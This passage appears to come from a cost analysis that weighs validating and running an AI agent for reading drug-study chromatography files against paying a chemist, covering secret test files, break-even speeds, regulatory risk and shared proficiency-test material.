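Testing a new model version costs less if the laboratory has kept its test files secret and hasn't tuned the instructions to them. It can then rerun the same 200 trials and pay mainly for computing, paperwork and investigations, about $10,200 on the figures above. If the laboratory suspects that the files have ended up in a training set, replacing them would roughly triple the cost.

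### Compared with a chemist

The agent has to save more work than its checks create. A chemist reading all 3,000 study files at six minutes each would need 300 hours, or $30,000. The agent costs $45,780 for the first study, including validation, checks in every run and its own computing, so the chemist is cheaper for one study.

A second study of the same drug with the same model version needs no new validation or script, so the agent costs about $11,200. The two studies together cost $57,000 with the agent, compared with $60,000 with the chemist. Each further study with the agent saves nearly $19,000.

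The comparison depends on how fast the chemist works. Conventional software finds most peaks, and for clean data she may need only a minute to confirm each one. At that speed she costs $5,000 a study, which is less than the checks in every run, so the agent never recovers its cost. The break-even point is about two minutes a peak. An agent is therefore easier to justify on messy data that takes people a long time, but trustworthy answers are also harder to make for that data.

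If a regulator's rejection of the concentrations would force the company to repeat a $2 million trial, the checks in every run would pay for themselves by lowering the chance of rejection by 0.74 percentage points. The validation would have to lower it by about 1.5 points. Nobody has measured how much either would lower it for an AI agent, so a company would have to guess. CMS and CDC faced a similar problem with the CLIA rule and gave no figure for its benefits.

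The cheapest way to cut the cost is for sites to share test files with known answers. In this budget, a site in a ten-site programme pays about $2,600 for its part of the outside test files, while a site that builds the same files alone pays about $25,600. However, each extra site that receives a file makes it more likely to leak before the next site has analysed it. CMS and CDC ran into a related limit in 2022, when they considered requiring programmes to check how each new batch of PT material behaves on analysers from several groups of laboratories. They decided this would be too expensive and "ultimately unworkable".
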